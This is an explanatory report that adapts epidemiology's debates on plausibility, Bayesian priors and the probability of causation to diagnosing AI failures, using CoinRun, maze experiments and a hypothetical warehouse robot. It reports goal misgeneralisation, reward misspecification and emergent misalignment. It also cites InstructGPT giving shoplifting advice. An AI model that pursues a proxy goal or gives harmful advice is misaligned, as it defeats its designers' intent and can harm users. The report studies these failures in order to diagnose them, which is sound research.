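# Eliciting prior probabilities for the causes of AI failures

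## The objection that plausibility is only prior belief

Eliciting a prior probability means using a structured procedure to get someone to state, as a number, how likely a claim is before a given piece of evidence comes in. Risk analysts have done this with experts on air pollution, for example. In this report, the claims are hypotheses that a particular factor or process caused a failure in an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or causes failures of a given kind. Investigators can usually think of several such hypotheses, and they often disagree about which deserve attention. Epidemiologists have argued over the same difficulty for much longer under the name of plausibility, which is how well a causal hypothesis fits what people already believe about how such things work.

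A recurring example in that argument comes from a writer named Cheever, who in 1861 mocked the causes that people read into coincidences. He imagined a stranger who catches typhus during a night in the steerage of an emigrant ship and blames the vermin on the bodies of the sick. Cheever considered this explanation absurd, but body lice do transmit typhus. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, quote the passage to warn against rejecting a hypothesis because it sounds silly.

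### Hill's nine viewpoints

Much of plausibility's standing in epidemiology comes from Austin Bradford Hill, a British medical statistician. In *The Environment and Disease*, his January 1965 address to a new section of the Royal Society of Medicine, Hill considered a common problem in industrial medicine, in which an illness occurs together with some feature of the workplace more often than chance would explain. He asked what a doctor should look at before calling the feature a cause. Hill declined to define causation. For his purposes, it was enough to know whether changing the feature would change how often the illness occurred.

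Hill offered nine viewpoints. The first was strength. Chimney sweeps once died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils. Consistency means that different people find the association in different places and by different methods, as when the US Surgeon General's committee found the link between smoking and lung cancer in 29 retrospective and 7 prospective inquiries. Specificity means that the harm is limited to particular workers and diseases. Among nickel refiners in South Wales, the excess of lung and nasal cancer occurred only among those in the chemical processes. Temporality means that the cause comes first, and a biological gradient is a rise in harm with dose, such as the rise in lung-cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked daily. Coherence means that the causal reading does not seriously conflict with the known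 facts of the disease. Hill also wanted doctors to consider experiment, such as whether the illness recedes after someone reduces the dust, and analogy, such as accepting slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy after thalidomide.

Plausibility was sixth on Hill's list. He thought it helpful, but called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what looks biologically plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He too told the story of the steerage passenger, crediting it to an unnamed prize essayist, and added that eighteenth-century biology provided no evidence for or against the excess of cancer in sweeps. He considered none of the nine items on his list indispensable. Höfler (2005) remarks in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* that the address nevertheless became famous as a checklist, which Hill never intended it to be.

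### The objection

Rothman and Greenland find exceptions or ambiguities in nearly every item on the list, and consider only the rule that causes precede their effects to be beyond argument. They grant that biological plausibility is an important concern, but object that judgements of it are "too often not based on logic or data, but only on prior beliefs".

This charge is harsher than Hill's. Hill thought a true hypothesis might look implausible because biologists did not yet know enough, a problem that more research would fix. Rothman and Greenland suspect that a verdict of "implausible" may not rest on any knowledge. Nobody in 1861 knew how typhus spread, so Cheever could not have had evidence that ruled out lice. Cheever had an idea of what an adequate cause should look like, and vermin did not fit it. But Rothman and Greenland say this happens "too often", not always, and they immediately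 add that biological knowledge does matter when evaluating a new hypothesis, though it is hard to apply.

Dismissals of this kind have led to deaths. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, recall the case of Semmelweis, a physician in nineteenth-century Vienna. He noticed that far more mothers died of sepsis in the clinic where births were attended by medical students, who came straight from autopsies, than in the clinic run by midwives. When the students changed clinics, the higher death rate moved with them, and disinfecting hands greatly reduced it. Semmelweis could not explain the mechanism, and most leading obstetricians took another fifty years to accept his conclusion.

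Stories like these have a selection problem. Doctors have also dismissed many odd associations that really were coincidences, and nobody retells those. The typhus and sepsis cases show that an implausible hypothesis can be true, but not how often this happens. Someone deciding how much attention to give the next implausible hypothesis needs to know that frequency.

### Putting a number on the belief

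Rothman and Greenland consider one remedy, the Bayesian approach to inference, which requires analysts to state, on a scale from 0 to 1, how certain they are of their prior beliefs and of new hypotheses. In their view, stating these numbers makes an analyst's dogmatism or open-mindedness public, since a value near 0 or 1 indicates a strong commitment. It also gives other people something to test against new evidence.

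Someone who calls an explanation "ridiculous" could mean that it has one chance in a hundred or no chance at all. The difference is hard to notice in conversation, but it matters in Bayes's rule, because evidence can raise a prior of 0.01 but not a prior of zero.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

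$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The prior odds, on the right, come from the prior probability (or just "prior"), which is the probability a person gives H before taking E into account. The likelihood ratio, which multiplies them, is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is, and here the rival is that H is false. The posterior odds are on the left. Dividing them by one plus the odds gives the posterior probability, which is the probability of H after taking E into account. The equation follows from P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). The same formula holds for "not H", and dividing the first by the second cancels P(E).

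Suppose, using invented numbers, that a finding would turn up 60% of the time if H were true and 10% of the time if H were false. Its likelihood ratio is 6. Three people with different priors see the finding.

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Odds after the finding | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0606 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three accept the finding and give it the same weight. The person who started at 0.20 now thinks H more likely than not. The person who started at 0.01 still thinks H unlikely, but nearly six times more likely than before. Two more findings of the same strength, each independent of the others whether or not H is true, would raise the 0.20 to 0.98 and the 0.01 to 0.69. Enough evidence can therefore persuade even a stubborn sceptic, and anyone can calculate beforehand how much it will take. The person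 who started at 0 will never move, because zero times any number is zero. An analyst who writes down 0 is declaring that no experiment is worth running, and Rothman and Greenland want commitments of that sort stated openly.

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and people easily forget the second. Rothman and Greenland imagine someone who believes that swamp gas causes malaria and tests this by draining some swamps and leaving others. Malaria falls where the swamps were drained, as the hypothesis predicts. It would also fall if mosquitoes carry the disease, since mosquitoes breed in swamps. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore close to 1, so the result barely changes the odds between them, even though it seemed to strongly support swamp gas.

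Better evidence comes from a point on which rival theories disagree. Women on oestrogen replacement had more endometrial cancer, and Horwitz and Feinstein suggested that the drug only caused bleeding, which sent women to the doctor, who then found cancers early. If so, risk should be highest among women who had used oestrogen only briefly, because the bleeding starts soon after the drug does. If oestrogen causes the cancer, risk should rise with longer use. The association was the same in long-term and short-term users, and Rothman and Greenland consider the early-detection theory refuted for all but a small fraction of cases. Strictly, though, the causal theory's prediction also failed, since risk did not rise with longer use. Calling only the early-detection theory refuted leaves out this second failure, which a likelihood ratio would take into account.

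None of this shows whether 0.20 was the right prior. Bayes's rule specifies how to get from prior to posterior but provides almost no guidance on choosing the prior, so two people can apply it correctly and reach posteriors of 0.60 and 0.057. Rothman and Greenland therefore conclude that the Bayesian approach cannot turn plausibility into an objective criterion of causation. The approach does separate disagreements about how strong the evidence is from disagreements about what people believed before they saw it, which are usually confused.

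Höfler describes a way to use that separation, which he calls reverse Bayesian analysis. One starts from the desired conclusion, works out which priors would lead to it, and then asks how credible those priors are. He applies the method to priors about bias in a study, but it also works for a causal hypothesis. If the likelihood ratio is 6, a person needs a prior of at least 1/7, about 0.14, to reach even odds. Two colleagues who cannot agree on a prior may still agree that it is below 0.14.

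### The case for mechanisms

A mechanism is the process by which a cause supposedly produces its effect. So far, this report has treated mechanisms only as stories that people find easy or hard to believe. But biologists also study mechanisms through experiments, and a belief based on those experiments is more than prejudice. How should such a belief count?

Savitz (2021), in *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, answers by separating whether a study is valid from whether an exposure causes disease. An epidemiological study's validity depends only on its freedom from bias and random error, regardless of whether it agrees with laboratory findings. For example, when studies linked magnetic fields from power lines to cancer, biophysicists and engineers objected that the findings must be wrong because they contradicted established physics. Savitz calls this logically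 impossible, because a spurious association must result from something within the studies, such as a skewed selection of subjects or poor measurement. When a panel judges whether an exposure causes disease, however, Savitz wants it to consider mechanistic evidence as an independent contribution, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) does.

His distinction fits well into Bayes's rule. The study supplies a likelihood ratio, and the biology supplies either the prior or a second likelihood ratio. An analyst must count the biology only once. Say the prior is 0.20, a laboratory result has a likelihood ratio of 3 and an epidemiological study has one of 6. If the two are independent, the odds go from 0.25 to 4.5, a probability of 0.82. An analyst who then triples the study's likelihood ratio because the laboratory result agrees with it gets odds of 13.5, or a probability of 0.93,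 without any further evidence. Bayes's rule also gives the physicists' argument more weight than Savitz does. Physics cannot have caused an error in the power-line studies, but a low prior based on physics makes it more probable that they contain one.

Savitz also thinks epidemiologists are generally incapable of interpreting biological evidence accurately, because biology's methods are as subtle as their own. He would have specialists from each discipline assess their own line of evidence before anyone combines the results.

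Philosophers called evidential pluralists go further than Savitz. They hold that establishing a causal claim requires both a correlation and a mechanism that could account for it, and that both must be established. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend this position in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* and fairly report the criticisms of mechanistic reasoning. Miriam Solomon observes that accounts of mechanisms are typically incomplete but give an illusion of completeness. Jeremy Howick lists treatments that were recommended on the basis of mechanistic reasoning and proved useless or harmful, among them bloodletting, antiarrhythmic drugs and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. Alex Broadbent calls the discovery of mechanisms a good goal for causal inference but "a lousy method".

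Jones and colleagues reply that "mechanistic" describes what a study is about and implies nothing about its quality. Some mechanistic studies are randomised trials, and reviewers can score any of them for risk of bias, like any other study. Because laboratory work and population studies tend to go wrong in different ways, agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement among studies of one kind. A reviewer who has to consider every relevant study also has less freedom to select the ones they prefer. However, the reply comes from proponents of evidential pluralism (Williamson, one of the four authors, helped to found the theory in 2007), and the errors are only partly independent, since Jones and colleagues concede that the tendency to publish positive results affects all studies. Neither reservation undermines their best point, which is that Howick's cases count against people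 who trusted a mechanism without checking the outcome, and evidential pluralists require that check.

Hill himself seems to have reasoned this way. *Protocol*, the published plan for a review of the evidence on face masks, recounts that he ran the first randomised controlled trial, which tested streptomycin against tuberculosis of the lungs. The results were positive, but he did not take them as establishing that the drug worked, because he knew of a mechanism, antimicrobial resistance, that undermined the claim.

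The defence therefore covers mechanisms that somebody has tested. It is weaker for the untested explanations that researchers suggest for their results near the end of an article. Buis and van Roosmalen accept that, by Bayes's theorem, a known or plausible mechanism raises the probability that an association is real. They also point out that there is no standard framework for combining the two, so researchers can propose whichever mechanism suits their finding. Plausibility of that sort is easy to claim, and it favours the familiar. New associations that laboratory science cannot yet explain get the least credit, yet Buis and van Roosmalen argue that epidemiology adds most in those cases.

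### What moves epidemiologists' verdicts

In *A psychometric experiment in causal inference to estimate evidential weights*, Holman, Arnold-Reed and colleagues (2001) measured how epidemiologists weigh these considerations in practice. They gave 159 epidemiologists in Australia and New Zealand 12 summaries each of evidence about a chemical exposure and a disease. A computer had generated 1,748 different summaries, varying 19 characteristics of the evidence according to distributions fixed in advance. For each summary, the epidemiologist decided whether to call the relation causal. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each characteristic shifted the odds of a causal verdict.

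Statistical significance was among the strongest influences. A P-value between 0.001 and 0.05 multiplied the odds of a causal verdict by 4.5, and one below 0.001 multiplied them by 7.2. If 20% of epidemiologists would call a summary causal without a significant result, those multipliers would raise the share to about 53% and 64%. Hill, by contrast, told his audience in 1965 that significance tests are a reminder of what chance can do and add nothing beyond that to the proof of a hypothesis. He recalled a study of Lancashire cotton workers in which he had filled 36 tables without running a single test.

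These multipliers describe how often epidemiologists answered "causal", so they are not likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is under rival hypotheses. A yes-or-no verdict also hides the prior. Two people who both answer "causal" may assign that hypothesis probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, and someone who answers "not causal" may have considered it seriously or not at all.

There is some historical evidence that plausibility influences real decisions. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* examines six judgements about whether smoking causes a particular cancer. Strength of association and coherence, which in that paper includes biological plausibility, appeared to matter most. The cancers that the reports attributed to smoking were exactly those with an odds ratio above 3.0, and also exactly those for which human pathology studies existed. Consistency mattered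 less. In 1982, 16 of 18 studies of bladder cancer were positive, but the report did not conclude that smoking was a cause, although 14 of 17 had been enough for cancer of the larynx in 1964. Because strong associations and supporting pathology always occurred together in these six cases, nobody can tell which of the two influenced the judgements. Holman's simulated summaries have the advantage that the experimenters could vary one characteristic while holding another constant.

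### The same problem in AI failures

Engineers who investigate an AI failure often find that more than one explanation fits the evidence. Suppose a warehouse robot that performed well in training starts leaving parcels by the door of a new building instead of on the shelves. One hypothesis is goal misgeneralisation, in which training rewarded the intended behaviour correctly, but the system keeps its skills in a new situation while pursuing a different goal. Another is reward misspecification, in which training rewarded something other than what the designers wanted. Either could explain the robot's behaviour, and two engineers who have seen the same logs may already hold firm and opposite views about which is more plausible.

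## Stating a cause of failure so that it can have a probability

A probability can only attach to a proposition, a statement that is either true or false, and two people's probabilities are only comparable if they are for the same proposition. If one engineer investigating the warehouse robot gives a probability of 0.7 that "it was goal misgeneralisation", and another gives 0.3, they may disagree about the robot, or they may be judging different propositions. The first could mean that the robot competently did the wrong task, and the second that its network stores a wrong goal. One could also have this robot in mind, and the other warehouse robots in general.

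### What the definitions describe

Both standard definitions of goal misgeneralisation describe behaviour. The earlier one comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in new situations after training, where the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one.

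"Appears to" needs a test, and Langosco and colleagues offer one. They compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. In one, the path comes from something that pursues a reward function R. In the other, it comes from a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes and pursues nothing. The analyst knows neither R nor d, so each explanation averages over the possibilities:

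$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The η terms are priors over reward functions and over devices. The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if reward in the new situations is low and, on average, the first quantity exceeds the second. Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial paths across a grid. Paths that always led to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for paths that imitated a memorised route and wandered randomly elsewhere.

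This definition therefore already contains prior probabilities, so an analyst who assigns different probabilities to the possible goals may classify the same behaviour differently. Langosco and colleagues concede that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. In their main experiments, they instead proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

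*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a definition intended to also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, for example with a better prompt or a little further training. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

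The definitions differ mainly in whether the model must have been able to pursue the intended goal. For example, the shelves in the new building might be higher than the robot's arm can reach, and the robot might carry each parcel carefully to the door and put it down. Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, this can count as goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because no quick tuning would get the parcels onto the shelves. Two engineers who agreed on every fact about this robot could therefore give goal misgeneralisation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 because they were using different definitions.

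Neither definition refers to anything inside the system. Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also defines goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, and introduces internally represented goals as a separate concept. This division is sensible because the further claim that the robot's network represents "parcels by the door" as its goal needs evidence from the network as well as from the logs.

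Recent papers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" more loosely. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which covers agents built on language models, describes it as a policy that achieves the intended objectives in training but pursues a different one at deployment. This description omits the capability requirement. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places it in a wider family of unintended generalisation that also includes emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model misbehave broadly. Some of that training consists of harmful advice, so the training signal was hardly correct. A question about the whole family would therefore mix cases that the 2022 definition keeps apart.

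*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the split between capability and goal as a sensible abstraction from behaviour, but raises a different difficulty for agents that plan by setting themselves targets. To judge whether a target is worth pursuing, such an agent must also judge whether it can reach it, and making that judgement is itself a capability. One internal fault can therefore produce both capability failures and goal failures, and an expert asked which kind occurred might have no good answer.

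Because goal misgeneralisation is defined by behaviour, "the robot failed because of goal misgeneralisation" explains very little. It classifies the failure, much as "fever" classifies an illness. It rules out some things, such as a robot that merely got stuck, but does not identify what made the robot learn the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for such learning. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. These conditions are not sufficient, because whether the agent learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on one solution when several fit the data.

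### Telling it apart from a faulty reward

Shah and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, the objective they write down, and the objective that best describes how the system behaves. Reward misspecification is a gap between what the designers want and the written objective, while goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the written objective and the system's behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues give a practical way to distinguish a misspecified reward from goal misgeneralisation. Behaviour caused by a misspecified reward scores highly on the training reward, while behaviour caused by goal misgeneralisation scores poorly. If the warehouse engineers still have their reward function, they can apply it to the logs from the new building and see how much reward a parcel by the door receives.

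The check requires knowing what the training signal would have been, and sometimes nobody does. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation, because if training contained few harmful questions, "give an informative answer" fitted the training data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the signal was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were quite noisy, with raters on both sides. Shah and colleagues did not decide between the two explanations.

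The two faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalise badly from what they specified. A questionnaire that makes experts choose between the two faults rules out the possibility that both contributed.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. The level ends when the agent dies, gets the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

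Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agents received it only for getting the coin, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same reward.

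Langosco and colleagues plot on a graph how often their agents failed. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and give percentages. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline that ignored the coin and switched at random between ways of moving right got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also watched the trained agent jump up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

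The agent missed the coin on 41% of levels, but that figure includes levels where it died on the way. Langosco and colleagues count a miss as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still reaches the end of the level. An expert asked for "the failure rate" could reasonably estimate either the rate of all misses or the rate of goal misgeneralisation.

In a further test, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable to find out whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Yet its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall. So "the agent's goal was to reach the wall" is false as a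 description of its behaviour but fits the critic's estimates. Before giving that statement a probability, people would have to agree whether it refers to the agent's behaviour or to the critic's estimates.

The most informative step was to change the supposed cause. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. When only 2% of training levels had them, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. The failures largely disappeared when the researchers changed where the coin lay in training, which is much stronger evidence that the fixed coin was a cause than a correlation would have been.

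However, Langosco and colleagues tested no share between 0 and 2%, and the 2% figure does not carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and most of the separating levels had the cheese elsewhere. With standard training, agents in that game and in a game about keys and chests misgeneralised until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, a share of 1% was enough to prevent this.

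Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that training may not prevent misgeneralisation if the goals differ on only a small share α of training levels. If the best possible score on any level is at most 1, an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. Because training never finds the exact optimum, they assumed it accepts any agent whose average score is within ε of the best. An agent that pursues the proxy is therefore acceptable whenever α ≤ ε. The theorem shows that misgeneralisation is possible under these conditions, but they did not model the inductive biases that would make it likely or unlikely.

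One possible remedy is to use training methods that seek out the levels on which an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of the methods tested succeeded at a share of 1%, where standard training failed. In the keys game, however, one of them did worse than standard training because it misjudged the best possible score. The hypothesis "the training levels caused the failure" therefore needs a comparison that specifies the training method, because replacing 1% of the levels might have made no difference under one method and prevented the failure under another.

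### Three questions about the same cause

Investigators may want to know whether goal misgeneralisation ever occurs in systems like theirs, what share of such systems' failures it contributes to, or whether the failure they are investigating would have happened without it. An expert could answer 0.99 to the first question, 0.10 to the second and 0.60 to the third without contradicting themselves.

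CoinRun nearly settles the first question for game-playing agents, because one clear case is enough. It provides almost no information about the second, because Langosco and colleagues designed their levels to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say that many of their own examples were also deliberately designed, and so reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice. To estimate the share, someone would have to collect failures that nobody arranged and investigate each one.

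The third question is about a single case. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2016) discusses it for courts that must decide whether a drug caused a particular patient's illness. Its example is Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and recovered within 30 minutes, and the question is whether the aspirin cured her. In a large, well-run trial, 30% of people with headaches recovered in that time with aspirin and 12% without.

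Write R₁ = 1 if Ann recovers with aspirin and R₀ = 1 if she recovers without it. The probability of causation is the probability that she would not have recovered without aspirin, given that she took it and did recover:

$$PC = P(R_0=0 \mid \text{took aspirin},\ R_1=1)$$

The trial cannot reveal this number, because nobody both takes the aspirin and does without it. But it does set limits. Out of 100 people like Ann, 30 recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. At most, those 12 are all among the 30, which leaves 18 of the 30, or 60%, who owe their recovery to the aspirin. At the other extreme, none of the 12 is among the 30, and all 30 owe it to the aspirin. The probability therefore lies between 0.6 and 1. In general, if the risk ratio RR is the rate with the cause divided by the rate without it,

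$$PC \;\ge\; \max\left\{0,\; 1-\frac{1}{RR}\right\}$$

and the upper limit is usually 1. A risk ratio above 2 puts the probability above one half. A ratio below 2 does not put it below one half, although it is tempting to think so. Even these limits depend on strong conditions. The trial must compare like with like, Ann must resemble the people in it, and her decision to take aspirin must not itself carry information about how she would fare.

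Armstrong and colleagues' figures provide an AI example. Their company's own algorithm, ACE, worked out two possible goals, asked a human which was right, and trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with displaced coins. Its agent then missed the coin in 28.30% of test levels, against 40.87% for the standard agent. The risk ratio is 1.44. If the two sets of test levels are comparable, then on a level where the standard agent missed the coin, the probability that the ACE agent would have got it is between 0.31 and 1.

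That range is too wide to be very useful, but AI researchers can narrow it in a way that doctors cannot. A given seed number always generates the same CoinRun level, so researchers can run both agents on every level where the standard agent failed and count how often the other one succeeds. Some randomness in play remains, and the result also depends on how the second agent was trained. The ACE agent had extra practice on the new levels as well as a corrected goal, so its successes cannot all count as evidence about the goal. An agent trained in the same way as the standard one, except with some coins displaced, would be a better comparison. One CoinRun training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, but developers of a large language model may be unwilling to retrain it to explain one failure, which would leave them with limits like Ann's.

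Choosing the comparison is partly a matter of policy. Dawid and colleagues mention lawsuits over the health costs of smoking, in which tobacco companies could argue that smokers die early and so save money. Courts have usually excluded that argument and compared the real world with one in which people live just as long but smoke less and are healthier. An AI investigator faces a similar choice, because "without goal misgeneralisation" could mean a robot with the right goal, a robot that stops when it enters an unfamiliar building, or no robot.

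Often the investigators also do not know whether the supposed cause was present. Dawid and colleagues then multiply the probability of causation by the probability that the cause was present, given the failure. For example, the engineers might think it 50% likely that every training building had its shelves beside the door. If the probability of causation would then be between 0.6 and 1, the product is between 0.3 and 0.5. An expert who gives 0.4 might be unsure about the training buildings, about their effect, or about both, so it is better to ask for the two probabilities separately.

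A referee objected that a proper Bayesian should give the probability of causation a single value, since otherwise someone could exploit the analyst with a set of bets. Dawid and colleagues replied that this argument only covers bets that somebody can settle, and nobody can settle whether Ann would have recovered without aspirin. They are right about Ann, but whether the argument covers an AI failure depends on how we word the causal claim, because someone can settle a bet on what a retrained system would do.

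### Why the probabilities need not sum to one

Because a failure can have several causes, their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, although people often expect them to. In Rothman and Greenland's example, turning a switch makes a light go on only if there is also power, sound wiring and a working bulb. They call each of these a component cause and the complete set a sufficient cause. Component causes work together, so the same event can depend on all of them.

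They illustrate the consequence with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 1 | 3 |
| Smoker | 4 | 12 |

The rate among people who both smoke and drink is 12. If the differences in rates are all causal, the rate would be 3 without smoking, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. It would be 4 without alcohol, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two percentages add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes and are counted twice. The 75% is also 1 − 3/12, the lower limit that Dawid and colleagues would set on the probability of causation for one of these smokers.

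Scientists have made mistakes by overlooking that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health attributed up to 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares that others had attributed to smoking, diet and alcohol, and replied that too little remained. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because a case that needed both asbestos and smoking belongs in both shares. The 40% may still have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtracting the other shares.

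Training data and inductive biases are component causes in the same way. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Training had favoured neither colour nor shape, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, so the preference for colour must have come from the learner's inductive biases. In CoinRun, the coin's fixed position made "go right" a workable solution, and something about the learner made it the preferred one.

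Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers train two kinds of learner on two kinds of levels and count the failures per 100 test levels:

| | Learner favours position | Learner favours appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the end in training | 40 | 8 |
| Coin sometimes elsewhere in training | 4 | 2 |

Of the 40 failures in the first cell, moving some coins would have prevented 36 (90%), and changing the learner would have prevented 32 (80%). A laboratory that trains many learners on the same fixed-coin levels would see failures mainly in one kind of learner and blame the algorithm, while one that trains a single position-favouring learner on different levels would blame the data. Rothman and Greenland give a similar example, in which certain fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains considers the trait genetic, while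 one who feeds different kinds of corn to the susceptible strain considers it environmental.

Probabilities must add up to one only when the hypotheses exclude each other and cover every possibility. "The failure needed the fixed coin" and "the failure needed the learner's bias" can both be true. An expert may give them 0.9 and 0.8, which implies a probability of at least 0.7 that both are true, since 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the organisers insist on a total of one, the expert may scale the numbers down to 0.53 and 0.47. A reader would then conclude that the failure was about as likely as not to have needed the fixed coin, when the expert's probability for that is 0.9.

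### Two ways of asking

The simplest remedy is to ask about each cause separately, for example, "Would this failure have happened if the coin's position had varied in training and everything else had been the same?" Each answer can be any probability from 0 to 1, and the answers need not sum to 1. But separate answers leave out how the causes combine, and they mislead when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose the robot's training buildings and a faulty reward were each enough to make it leave parcels by the door. Removing only one would have changed nothing, so an expert could truthfully answer "yes, it would still have happened" to both questions.

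The alternative is to list combinations that exclude each other. For the warehouse robot, with invented numbers, an expert might write:

| What the failure needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both the training buildings and the learner's bias | 0.55 |
| The training buildings but not the bias | 0.20 |
| The bias but not the training buildings | 0.10 |
| Neither: something else | 0.15 |

The probabilities of the four combinations must sum to one, and they determine the probability of each cause, which is 0.75 for the training buildings and 0.65 for the bias. Each further cause doubles the number of combinations, so five causes give 32, more than most experts could judge carefully. Organisers would probably have to limit the combinations to the two or three causes that matter most.

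The last row is the catch-all hypothesis, that the cause is something not on the list. It covers a damaged sensor, two faults that were each enough to cause the failure, and explanations that nobody has thought of. Leaving it out gives it a prior of zero. Someone who listed only swamp gas as a cause of malaria could not have given mosquitoes any probability. The catch-all is awkward to use, though, because it doesn't predict anything definite. An expert can estimate how likely a log entry is if the sensor was damaged, but can hardly do so if the cause was "something else". When a specific suspicion within the catch-all becomes serious, the organisers should give it its own row and take its probability out of the catch-all.

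### One failure, two wordings

Suppose that in every building where the robot trained, the shelves stood next to the entrance. In the new building they are at the far end, and during its first week the robot leaves most parcels by the door. A badly worded hypothesis would be:

> The robot failed because of goal misgeneralisation.

This statement leaves open which definition applies, whether it includes a claim that the network has an internal goal, and what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed, so its supporters could defend it after almost any result. For example, if retraining in more varied buildings did not help, they could say the learner's bias was too strong.

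A better wording specifies the change, what stays the same and the result:

> If the shelves had stood away from the entrance in 10% of the training buildings, with the same reward function, network, training algorithm and amount of training, the robot would have put at least 90% of the parcels on the shelves in its first week in the new building.

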